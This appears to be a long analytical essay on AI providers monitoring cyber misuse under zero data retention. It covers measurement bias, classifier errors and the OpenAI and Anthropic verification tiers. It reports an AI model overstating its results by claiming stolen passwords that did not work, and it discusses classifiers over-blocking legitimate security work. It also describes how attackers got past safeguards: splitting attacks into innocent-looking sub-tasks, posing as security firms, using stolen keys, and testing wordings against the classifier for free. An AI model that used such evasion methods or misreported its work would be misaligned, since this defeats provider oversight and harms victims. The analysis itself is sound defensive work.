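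The espionage campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) was harder to recognise from a single request. Anthropic attributes it to GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms, and their software split each attack into small technical tasks for sub-agents. Each task looked legitimate "when evaluated in isolation".

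Anthropic states that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection in mid-September 2025. It then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them. Some of its evidence was metadata. At the attack's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second, which is too fast for a person. Far more data went into Claude than text came out, a sign that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a reader.

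These figures would exist under ZDR, so the alarm might have gone off anyway. This is an inference, because Anthropic doesn't say what it measured to conclude that the attack was "sustained". The figures are also ambiguous, because a company that runs coding agents overnight on a large code base sends many requests with long inputs and short outputs too.

Stored categories would have added little. Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, compared GTG-1002 with other banned accounts using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, though it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of actors they rated medium risk and fewer than several they rated low risk. It stood out because it chained the techniques into an attack that ran largely without human help, which a count of techniques doesn't capture.

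Without the content of the sessions, Anthropic could hardly have worked out whom to warn. It would also have struggled to separate real break-ins from imaginary ones, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. A signal derived from the model's answer might have recorded "credentials stolen" when nobody had stolen anything. An investigator with the full session can compare the claim with the command's output.

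Two smaller cases in Anthropic's August 2025 document show how much the need for stored traffic can vary. In October 2024, North Korean hackers created four accounts from network addresses and domains that security firms had already reported. Anthropic's automated systems banned two of the accounts immediately, and the hackers abandoned the others without sending a prompt. ZDR would have made no difference, since there was no content to keep. In the other case, Anthropic found a Russian-speaking malware developer with Clio, its tool for analysing conversations in bulk while protecting privacy. Samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public service for scanning suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing the code. To link those samples to Claude's output, Anthropic presumably needed the code or some fingerprint of it.

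Even full logs may not go back far enough. The Chinese group that Anthropic found through threat hunting had used Claude for nine months against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases. If a provider keeps logs for 30 days and flagged nothing earlier, an investigator would see only the last month of such a campaign. Anthropic doesn't explain how it reconstructed the earlier months.

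### Stolen keys and shared memory in 2026

A criminal is unlikely to obtain ZDR under their own name, because OpenAI and Anthropic each require approval for it. But an attacker who steals a customer's API key presumably gets that customer's retention setting too. Stolen keys appear in several of the cyber cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

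GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They took AI keys from companies they had broken into and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, automatically switched to a victim's keys after obtaining them, and later attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking activist, ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations using only stolen keys. The activist targeted 42 organisations, got inside at least 14, and rotated the keys so the requests blended in with those of the rightful owners.

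Suppose the 30 malicious requests in the worked example are mixed with 300 ordinary ones from the key's owner. The total score then has a variance of 330, so the provider has to raise its threshold to about 42.3, and the chance of catching the attack falls from 66% to about 7%. To do better, the provider has to separate the intruder's requests from the owner's, perhaps by network address or by the software that sent them.

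Anthropic doesn't say what first alerted it to these three campaigns, or whether any of the keys belonged to a ZDR customer. Its accounts of the attackers' tools and targets are detailed enough that it probably had session content for at least part of the activity. It also published network addresses used by some of the attackers. If those addresses came from its own request records, it would have them even for ZDR customers and could use them to link one attacker's activity across several stolen keys. Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends that providers analyse network data in this way to find services that pool accounts.

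The rightful owner of a stolen key may have better evidence than the provider, or may have none. If a company logs its own requests through a central server, those logs would not include requests that an intruder sends directly to Anthropic with a copied key, and the company might notice the misuse only from its bill.

Two espionage cases relied less on stolen keys and more on long-running automation. GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to Russian intelligence targeting, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two university students, targeted about 50 organisations and ran many agents in parallel. Anthropic does not say what triggered either investigation. Its investigators described the groups'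 workflows, targets and stolen data, so they probably relied on content in these cases too. With ZDR and no flagged sessions, they would have had only the timing and volume of the requests, any stored scores, and the account details.

Both groups also stored instructions outside the conversation. GTG-10007 saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing orders between sessions so that agents could resume where they had stopped, so a new session may begin by sending the provider a summary of the whole campaign. As with GTG-2002's instruction file, a real-time classifier might catch in one request what would otherwise take weeks of logs to find. How much a provider can see without storage therefore depends partly on where the attacker keeps the plan. An attacker who keeps it in ordinary software and gives the model only one narrow task at a time avoids revealing it this way.

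Fast attacks can finish before any of these methods detects them. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A provider that analyses its logs once a day could ban the account and warn the victim, but the data would already have been stolen. Even a provider that updates a running total after every request has to wait for enough requests to accumulate.

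Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in 2026 that it had observed APT45, a North Korean group, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test exploits. Google doesn't say what drew its attention to them. Metadata might show a long run of similar requests, but Google would need the content to tell that they concerned exploits. If a customer were exempt from prompt logging, Google would have little more than that pattern.

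In another case, Google's analysts found a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw, which criminals planned to use on a large scale. The analysts were highly confident that an AI model had helped to write it, because the code contained tutorial-style explanations and an invented severity score. They didn't believe the model was Gemini. Google therefore had the exploit but not the conversation that helped produce it, and has not named a provider that has that conversation. If the criminals used a commercial model, its provider could search its logs for the flaw, as long as it kept logs and the request was recent enough to still be in them. If they ran an open-weight model themselves, no provider would have logs of the request.

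### The cases that nobody publishes

The published cases include only attacks that somebody noticed, so they can't show how often zero data retention hides an attack. An attack can't appear among them if it left no usable record at the provider and no outsider traced it to an AI model.

Published cases also over-represent investigations with a lot of stored content. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned, chosen because there was enough detail to identify the techniques used. Accounts with no stored content would rarely qualify, and neither would accounts banned on metadata alone before they did anything, so the sample probably understates what a provider can achieve without content. This selection also affects estimates of how common each kind of misuse is.

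Both companies also had something to defend when they chose their examples. OpenAI was announcing a product for cross-request monitoring under ZDR, and Anthropic was justifying a 30-day retention rule that it expected to be unpopular, as Axios reported. The case studies support part of their argument, because they show campaigns made up of ordinary-looking tasks and investigators who used content to understand them. But none of the cyber cases in Anthropic's September document involved Fable or Mythos, the models the retention rule was written for. And detecting the clearest published trigger, GTG-1002's sustained activity, may not have required stored text.

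### What each kind of record reveals

The table shows what a provider could probably detect with three levels of record. "Full logs" means the provider stores prompts and responses, often for 30 days. "Derived signals only" means it stores only classifier scores, categories and metadata. "No record" means it keeps nothing about a request after processing it, although it still has the customer's account details. The entries are inferences from the worked example and the cases, and they assume that the provider analyses what it keeps.

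| Misuse | Full logs | Derived signals only | No record |
|---|---|---|---|
| One openly harmful request | Visible, with its details | Visible as a category and a time | A classifier can block it, but nobody can investigate it later |
| One long session that turns harmful | Visible | Partly visible, as rising scores | Visible only if a late request repeats the earlier conversation |
| Repeated rewording of a blocked request | Visible | Mostly visible, as a count of blocked requests | Each attempt looks like the first |
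| Separate questions about a weakness and about remote access | Visible if the provider links them to the same target | Weak, unless a signal identifies the target | Not visible |
| Extortion campaign | Visible, often with the victims | Probably visible, without the victims | A classifier can block a ransom note, but the campaign is not visible |
| Espionage split into routine tasks | Visible with analysis across sessions | Pace and volume may stand out, but the purpose is unclear | Not visible, unless a request contains the attacker's plan |
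| One campaign across several accounts | Visible if the provider can link the accounts | Weaker, and also depends on linking | Not visible |
| Attack with a stolen key | Visible if the provider can separate it from the owner's traffic | Weak, because the owner's traffic dilutes it | Not visible |
| Campaign across several providers | Each provider has its own part | Each has scores for its own part | Not visible |
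| Attack that a victim reports weeks later | Searchable until the log expires | The provider may find a suspicious account, but can't confirm the victim | Not visible, unless outside evidence names the account |

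## How missing traffic distorts measured misuse and model drift

Providers also use stored traffic to estimate how common cyber misuse is and whether it is becoming more common. They divide the number of misuse cases they find by the number of sessions they can read. If the sessions they can't read were a random sample, the estimate would be less precise but correct on average. Sessions under zero data retention (ZDR) are probably not a random sample, because customers chose ZDR.

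### Who is missing

Banks, security firms and software companies have strong reasons to choose ZDR because their prompts contain client data, unpatched flaws or source code. They also do more security work than most customers. A bank tests its own defences, and a security firm may write exploits every day. The unseen sessions therefore probably include more requests that look like attacks. This is inferred from what such companies do, and outsiders have no figures to check it.

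Published data shows only that usage differs between broad groups of customers. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that API customers used Claude more for coding and office tasks than Claude.ai website users did. In November 2025, the ten most common tasks made up 32% of API traffic and 24% of use on Claude.ai, according to Anthropic (2026). Website figures are therefore a poor guide to business traffic, but neither comparison isolates customers with zero data retention.

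Requests that look like attacks are not always misuse. The approval process for zero data retention should keep out many criminals, though not those who use a customer's stolen key. The unseen sessions could therefore trigger more alerts than the visible ones but contain less real misuse, or they could both trigger more alerts and contain more misuse.

### How far off the total could be

Let z be the share of sessions that the provider can't see. Then:

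total rate = (1 − z) × observed rate + z × unseen rate

Suppose the provider can't see 30% of sessions (z = 0.3) and finds 20 cases of misuse per 100,000 sessions it can see. The visible sessions contribute 0.7 × 20 = 14 to the total rate. If the unseen rate is one fifth of the observed rate, or 4 per 100,000, the total is 14 + 0.3 × 4 = 15.2 per 100,000. If it is five times the observed rate, or 100 per 100,000, the total is 14 + 0.3 × 100 = 44 per 100,000.

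The factor of five is an assumption. Without it, anywhere from none to all of the unseen sessions could be misuse, so the total could be between 14 and 30,014 per 100,000 sessions. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that the width of such a range equals the share of data that is missing, here 30%. Reading more of the visible sessions doesn't narrow the range. Assuming that the missing sessions resemble the others gives a single estimate of 20, but according to the paper, this assumption may greatly reduce credibility.

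A provider can narrow the range if it knows why the traffic is missing. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applies this idea to HIV tests in Malawi, where data were missing for several reasons. Suppose two thirds of the unseen sessions come from a cloud platform that stores nothing for any customer. Those customers didn't have to ask for ZDR, so the provider might assume they misuse the model at the observed rate. The misuse rate is then uncertain for only 10% of all sessions, and the same factor of five gives a total between 18.4 and 28. The assumption would be wrong if attackers picked the platform because it stores nothing.

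### A falling rate when nothing has changed

Missing traffic can also create a false trend. Suppose a provider handles 100,000 sessions a month, 10% of them from security teams. A classifier flags 1% of the security teams' sessions and 0.01% of the others. If half of the security teams' sessions move to zero data retention (ZDR) and the provider calculates its flag rate only from the sessions it can still read, the rate falls from about 0.11% to 0.06%, even if usage hasn't changed.

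| | Security sessions | Flags | Other sessions | Flags | Measured flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10,000 | 100 | 90,000 | 9 | 109 in 100,000, or 0.109% |
| After | 5,000 | 50 | 90,000 | 9 | 59 in 95,000, or 0.062% |

The measured rate has fallen by 43%, although every user is doing the same work with the same model. If a new safeguard had been released that month, the provider might credit it with the drop.

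The same move can hide model drift, a change in how a model behaves over time. Suppose an update makes the model twice as likely in both groups to produce output that the classifier flags. The provider would then count 118 flags in 95,000 sessions, or 0.124%, so the doubling would look like a 14% increase.

To avoid this, the provider can calculate a rate for each group and weight the groups by their share of all traffic. It still has account and billing records for ZDR customers, so it may know how many sessions each group ran. In the first example, the weighted rate is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.01% = 0.109%, as before. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) makes a similar adjustment in a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, so differences between users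 in a simple comparison could have reflected the kind of work they did rather than their skill. The study therefore compared sessions from the same month with the same kind of work, subject and estimated value, and from users in the same broad occupation group.

Weighting works only if the customers who leave resemble those who stay in the same group. Suppose half of the security sessions came from penetration testers, with a flag rate of 1.8%, and half from network defenders, with a rate of 0.2%. If all the testers move to ZDR, the weighted rate falls to 0.029%, about a quarter of the true figure.

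In 2026, Anthropic twice changed which traffic it could observe. In June, it made retention a condition of using Claude Fable 5. Anthropic said this change applied only to organisations that had zero data retention (ZDR), so it began keeping traffic only from those customers that it hadn't kept before. In September, it let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with ZDR until its new monitoring system was ready, CX Today reported. If measured misuse were lower for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5, the new model might be safer, or the companies with the most security work might have left the sample.

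### Adding the classifier's mistakes

So far, the calculations of misuse have assumed that the provider recognises every case it can see. A classifier makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of misuse that it flags, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of harmless sessions that it leaves alone. If p is the true rate of misuse, the share of sessions flagged is:

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

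The first term counts correct flags and the second counts false alarms. Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models that grade text:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose a classifier flags 0.12% of sessions, with a specificity of 99.9% and a sensitivity of 80%. Then the true rate of misuse is p = 0.0002 / 0.799, or about 0.025%. In every 100,000 sessions, the classifier flags about 20 of the 25 real cases, along with about 100 harmless sessions. A provider that reported the flag rate as the rate of misuse would overstate it almost fivefold.

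The corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. It would double to 0.05% if the specificity were 99.92% instead of 99.9%, and fall to zero if it were 99.88%. To measure specificity to within 0.02 percentage points, people would have to check roughly 100,000 harmless sessions, and they can't check sessions whose text the provider has deleted.

Specificity also differs between groups of users. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) reported that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged several clusters of programming questions about security or networking. If security teams trigger more false alarms, the classifier's average specificity on the remaining traffic rises when they move to zero data retention.

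If all 109 flags in the earlier example were false alarms, the classifier's specificity before the move was 99.891%. If the provider keeps using that figure after the flag rate drops to 0.062%, and sensitivity is 80%, the formula gives a misuse rate of −0.059%. Negative results also occur when specificity is estimated from too few labelled examples. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of AI-generated film and product recommendations, three of four corrected rates for one catalogue fell below zero because the specificity estimate used only three. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative results to zero. Doing so here would be a mistake, because the negative rate is a useful sign that the specificity figure is out of date.

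A new model can cause the same problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes the grader errs equally often on each. If a new model explains security flaws at greater length, a classifier may flag more of its harmless answers, and the provider may mistake this for a rise in misuse.

The formula cannot correct the measured rate when a classifier flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automated judge that found only about a fifth of the known kinds of error in AI agents that handle transactions. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and the paper concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge provides almost no information about the true rate.

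Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists had to estimate infection rates when only some people took a test and the tests missed some infections. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) sets limits on both problems and works out which infection rates remain possible. An AI provider could likewise correct its observed misuse rate for flagging errors, then allow for unseen traffic. If the corrected rate is 25 per 100,000, 30% of sessions are unseen, and the unseen rate is within the same factor of five of the corrected rate, the total lies between 19 and 55 per 100,000. Starting from the raw flag rate of 120 would give 91 to 264, which doesn't overlap with the corrected range.

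### Telling a change in the model from a change in its users

A measured rate depends on the model, its users and the classifier. To attribute a change to one of them, a provider has to hold the other two constant, which is difficult with live traffic. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how long Claude Code works before it stops or a user interrupts it. The longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. During the decline, the number of users doubled, and people returning from holiday may have switched from hobby projects to narrower work tasks. Anthropic suggested both explanations but could not say how much each contributed.

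The timing of a change can help identify its cause. The earlier rise was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic took as a sign that better models were not the only cause. But timing is less useful when a provider changes its retention terms on the day it releases a model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

Several methods could recover some of what is missing:

| Method | Detects a change in the model | Detects a change in users | Includes ZDR traffic |
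|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of flagged sessions | Yes, but mixed with changes in users | Yes, but mixed with changes in the model | If the provider counts flags before deleting the text |
| Automated summaries of usage | Weakly | Yes, for common uses | Not in Anthropic's 2024 system |
| Panel of the same volunteers | Yes, if their work stays similar | Only among the volunteers | If ZDR customers join |
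| Fixed tests in the customer's environment | Yes, for the behaviour tested | No | Yes, without using customers' prompts |

**Counters.** A provider can count flags as traffic passes through and keep only the totals. In the earlier example, this would remove the false trend, because the provider would still count the 50 flags that moved to ZDR. Counting requests and answers separately would also help show whether the model or its users had changed. If users make as many suspicious requests as before but the model answers more of them, the model has probably changed. If suspicious requests rise and the share answered stays the same, the users have probably changed. A provider that updates its classifier should run the old and new versions together for a while to compare their counts.

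Small totals can reveal what one person did. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise, so that any result is almost as likely with one person's data as without it. A setting called ε controls how close the two probabilities must be, and a smaller ε means more noise. To protect a single session with ε = 1, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 to a count, so a fall from 109 flags to 59 would still be obvious. To protect a user who may have run 100 sessions, the noise has to be 100 times larger, or about 141, which is more than either count. With 10 million sessions and 10,900 flags, the same noise would be an error of only about 1.3%. Differential privacy is therefore suitable for measuring rates in large populations, but it can't help find one intruder, because it hides what any one person did.

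In 2024, Anthropic published the design of Clio, its tool for analysing conversations in bulk. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar answers, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. Clio discards small groups and any summary that seems to contain private information. In a test on almost 20,000 invented conversations, it assigned 94% to the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

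Clio can reveal new kinds of use that no classifier looks for. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts generating spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. For this kind of safety work, Anthropic kept small groups of conversations and could trace results back to accounts. But Tamkin and colleagues concede that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Even the safety runs left out trusted organisations with ZDR, which the classifiers Clio was checking also missed.

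Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups each used it to study about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The pilot included no data from API customers or business subscriptions, and the Claude Code sessions came from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. So the pilot could not reveal much about security work at companies.

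Group size in these summaries is also a poor measure of how common a behaviour is. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that two runs on the same data produce different groups, and that the descriptions tend to exaggerate harm. It recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure prevalence. Anthropic's February study of agents found a related problem in API traffic. One of the riskiest groups of actions consisted of attempts to plant code that steals API keys, but Anthropic believes many such actions were security tests.

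Anthropic has since moved from occasional samples to continuous ones, and its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) draws on a sample of each day's conversations, including API traffic. Daily sampling makes it easier to date a change and shows how much the mix of users' requests varies when no model has changed. For example, the share of personal conversations rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. A provider that compared a new model's first weekend with the old model's last weekdays could mistake that difference for model drift.

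ZDR customers might refuse to be included in any such summaries. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio that recovered the medical history from up to 65% of invented patient chats. Anthropic considers such attacks possible but impractical, and an audit by a team at Imperial College London could not identify any users from the pilot's data. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider attackers as capable as theirs. *CanaryBench* (2026) raises a more specific concern for companies that write code, which is that summaries can repeat unique strings from the conversations, particularly when they quote. An API key is such a string. *Urania* (2025) addresses this by applying differential privacy to the summaries and using only keywords that several conversations share. This would probably keep API keys out of the summaries,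 but also any new attack technique that appears in only two or three sessions.

**Volunteer panels.** A provider could ask some customers to share their sessions and follow the same customers over time. If their work stays similar while the model changes, a shift in the results probably comes from the model. However, volunteers are rarely typical, and attackers are unlikely to volunteer at all. For its June report, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their usage. About 30% of them had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers. Anthropic invites some Claude Code users to share a transcript, but never those in organisations with zero data retention.

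A panel would be more useful if customers with ZDR let their own staff check a random sample of sessions and report only the totals. If they checked 30,000 sessions and found no misuse, the true rate in the sampled traffic would very likely be below 10 per 100,000 (as a rule of thumb, three divided by the number of sessions checked). If the sample represented all unseen traffic, the earlier range of 15.2 to 44 would shrink to between 14 and 17. A sample from the few companies willing to take part would not justify such a narrow range, and the check would miss any misuse the reviewers didn't recognise.

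**Fixed tests.** A provider can detect drift in the model alone by sending it the same test prompts every week. Customers could also run these tests in their own environments, where their instructions, tools and filters affect the model's behaviour, and return only the scores. If the provider runs the same tests on its own machines, a change in both sets of scores suggests that the model has changed, while a change in only the customer's scores suggests that the customer's setup has.

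With 500 harmful requests, a fall in the refusal rate from 90% to 80% would be more than four times the standard error, so the provider could be confident that the fall was real. Rare failures are much harder to detect. If the model does something dangerous once in 10,000 attempts, 500 tests have only about a 5% chance of triggering it. The tests also can't detect a change in users, so every score would stay the same if criminals started using a bank's stolen key.

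## Checks that work without keeping prompts

A provider that deletes prompts under zero data retention (ZDR) can still check each request while processing it, verify who holds the account, and look for unusual patterns in the account's metadata. Each of these checks leaves some misuse undetected.

### How a real-time classifier stops a request

A real-time classifier is usually a smaller AI model that runs alongside the main one. As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files, search results and saved memory. A developer can therefore trigger a block with text they never typed, such as when they ask Claude to summarise a web page about malware.

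The classifier can stop the model before it writes anything or partway through an answer. In Claude's apps and in Claude Code, a flagged cyber request to Opus 5 or Fable 5 goes by default to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. The user sees a notice, and Opus 4.8 handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the same block, because the flagged request is still in the conversation. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may also refuse.

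If the developer of a program that uses the API hasn't set up this switch, Anthropic returns a response with the stop reason "refusal" and the category "cyber". This gives the customer a derived signal too. A company could count these refusals for each of its developers, even if its provider kept nothing.

An attacker also learns from the notice that a particular wording failed. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests in three categories, including biology, even when it blocks them before any output. These are the categories with its lowest rates of false positives (harmless requests blocked by mistake) as of September 2026. It doesn't charge for cyber requests blocked at that stage, probably because too many of those blocks affect innocent users. Attackers can therefore test wordings against the cyber classifier for free.

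A classifier can therefore catch requests that are plainly harmful on their own, even under ZDR. But it leaves investigators with at most a label, and it misses campaigns in which each request looks ordinary.

### How often classifiers get it wrong

Anthropic deliberately blocks some cyber requests that it believes are harmless, as a "safety margin". *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) states that this margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier usually gets help only with requests in this margin.

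Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic suspended the model for all users. It found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, but it still trained a new classifier, which blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not publish how many more.

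The Hacker News (2026) and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, report other figures for Fable 5 from around its launch:

| Who measured | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions with a switch to a weaker model, on any topic | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis, a testing firm | Tasks in its general index that switched to Opus 4.8 | About 8%, mostly science questions |
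| Vals AI, a testing firm | Refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |
| An outside partner of Anthropic | Harmful single requests about cyberattacks, tried with 30 public methods of evading safeguards | None answered |

None of these figures is a false-positive rate for cyber requests. Anthropic's 5% includes justified blocks and is an average over all users, most of whom do no security work, so a security team could face blocks every day without noticeably changing it. Vals AI's figure is closer to what such a team would experience, but Vals AI's questions may include many that Anthropic means to block.

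For its GPT models, OpenAI claims only that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. The tests by Saebo and colleagues are more informative about cyber requests. In those tests, Astra came close to a crude sorting rule but did not beat it.

Even a low error rate is noticeable with coding agents because they make many model calls per session. The averages in *TraceLab* imply about 72 (nine requests of eight steps each). A classifier that wrongly stopped one call in 1,000 would interrupt about 7% of sessions, if its errors were independent.

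Anthropic has greatly reduced errors in another field, biology. In August 2026, it rewrote the rules that define what its biology classifier should block, adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches by about 85%. Progress on cyber has been slower, or at least less precisely reported. In September, Anthropic said that Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

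A provider can also base its rules on a clue about who is asking, such as whether they have a program's source code. In July, Anthropic allowed all users of Opus 5 to search source code for flaws but still blocked searches of compiled programs, which it considers more common in attacks. Developers usually have the source code of their own software, whereas outsiders often have only the compiled version. But this clue fails for stolen code and for open-source projects, whose code anyone can download.

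### What false blocks cost defenders

*False Positives*, an article on the news site it-daily, describes developers whose routine work on Fable 5 triggered a switch to another model. In one case, a request to find unused lines of code triggered a switch to Opus. Projects in C, C++ and Rust seemed to be affected most, and words such as "unsafe" and "hook" could be enough to cause a switch. "Unsafe" is an ordinary keyword in Rust, so a Rust developer can't easily avoid it. These are individual reports and don't show how common the problem is.

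Blocks do more harm when a defender has to act quickly, as Hugging Face did when it switched to open-weight models during the July attack. Mark Lambert, the product chief of the security company ArmorCode, argues that attackers "never waited for permission to use powerful AI", SecurityBrief reports. ArmorCode uses Anthropic's verified access, so it has an interest in the argument. He is right that criminals can use open-weight models or stolen keys, but many also use commercial models through ordinary accounts, where blocks slow them down.

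Model training involves the same trade-off. Anthropic found in June that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused legitimate ones more often.

Correcting a classifier's mistakes is harder when the provider has no copy of the blocked prompt. As of 30 November 2026, OpenAI asks approved security users whose requests are unexpectedly blocked to send the error message, the time, the request ID and a short redacted description of the task. If the customer has ZDR, that description may be all OpenAI's staff learn about what the classifier got wrong.

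### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

A provider can reduce false blocks by verifying security professionals and relaxing the classifiers for them. OpenAI started a pilot of this approach, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February 2026, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Teams that wanted even more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the three levels of access that existed by May. A user asked for an exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version, built a workflow to attack the live site. The prompt gave the site's address but no evidence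 that its owner had agreed, so OpenAI was relying on its approval of the account.

From 1 June, OpenAI also required individuals with access to its most permissive models to turn on Advanced Account Security, which protects against phishing. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login system was resistant to phishing.

In June, OpenAI described Trusted Access as the governance model for Daybreak, its line of security products. Customers could not resell their access, build it into a product or pass it to outside users, and they had to reserve an entire organisation or workspace for internal security work. The ban on sharing access matters for monitoring because verifying an account is of little use if strangers can send requests through it. Approved customers still had to arrange zero data retention separately.

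The tiers changed again as the models improved. In September, OpenAI planned to give only a group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber capabilities at first, then extend access through a tier called Daybreak Blue. As of 30 November, Blue covers defensive work such as malware analysis, and Daybreak Red covers authorised attacks on systems. Blue reduces refusals only on models up to GPT-6 Sol, which are no longer OpenAI's strongest. Customers need Red for the same reduction on GPT-6.2 Astra, and GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval on top of Red.

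Approval no longer relaxes safeguards automatically. An administrator has to enable Daybreak for particular users or projects, and a request must also include the setting that turns it on. This lets a company keep standard safeguards on most of its traffic. It does little against someone who steals an API key from an enabled project, because the thief can include the setting too. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also requires requests to come from network addresses on an approved list, so a thief can't simply use the key from another machine. If the project has ZDR, the customer must also set up Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's system for automated monitoring across requests.

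### Anthropic's verification programme

In April 2026, Anthropic similarly gave its strongest cyber model to a small group of organisations that protect critical software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Its wider scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, had one level in July and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* told customers with ZDR to set up a separate workspace with data retention turned on, and acknowledged that the company would sometimes reject eligible applicants by mistake.

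In October, Anthropic replaced the single level with three. The table's details come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as of 2 December 2026, and OpenAI's Daybreak terms of 30 November.

| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Blue, Red, and separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Defense, Red Team and Specialized |
| Open to individuals | Blue only | Defense only |
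| Limit on users | Not stated | 75 for Red Team, 25 for Specialized |
| Protection against key theft | List of approved addresses for GPT-6 Cyber | Keys expire within seven days or are not allowed |
| Security work for clients | Not allowed, but a separate partner programme exists | Needs separate approval for each service or product |
| Zero data retention | Not included | Only with an exemption for Fable or Mythos models |

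Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. An in-house red team, which attacks its own company's systems to test them, must supply proof of the company's security programme and show that its members are qualified. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government together review applications for the Specialized tier, which covers tests of systems such as power grids. No tier permits extortion or denial-of-service attacks.

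These requirements favour established companies. An independent penetration tester can't get the offensive tier from either provider. To qualify for Anthropic's, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Applicants for Red Team Access can expect to wait two weeks, and high demand was making the wait longer in December. A company already under attack may get Defense Access, which covers incident response, in about two days.

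Verification helps with requests that are equally useful to a tester and an intruder, because the provider at least knows that a real security team holds the account. But the provider doesn't know whether a bank named in a prompt has hired that team, or whether somebody else is using the account. A thief also gains more from a verified account than from an ordinary one, because the classifiers are more permissive for verified customers.

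### Do verified users need less monitoring?

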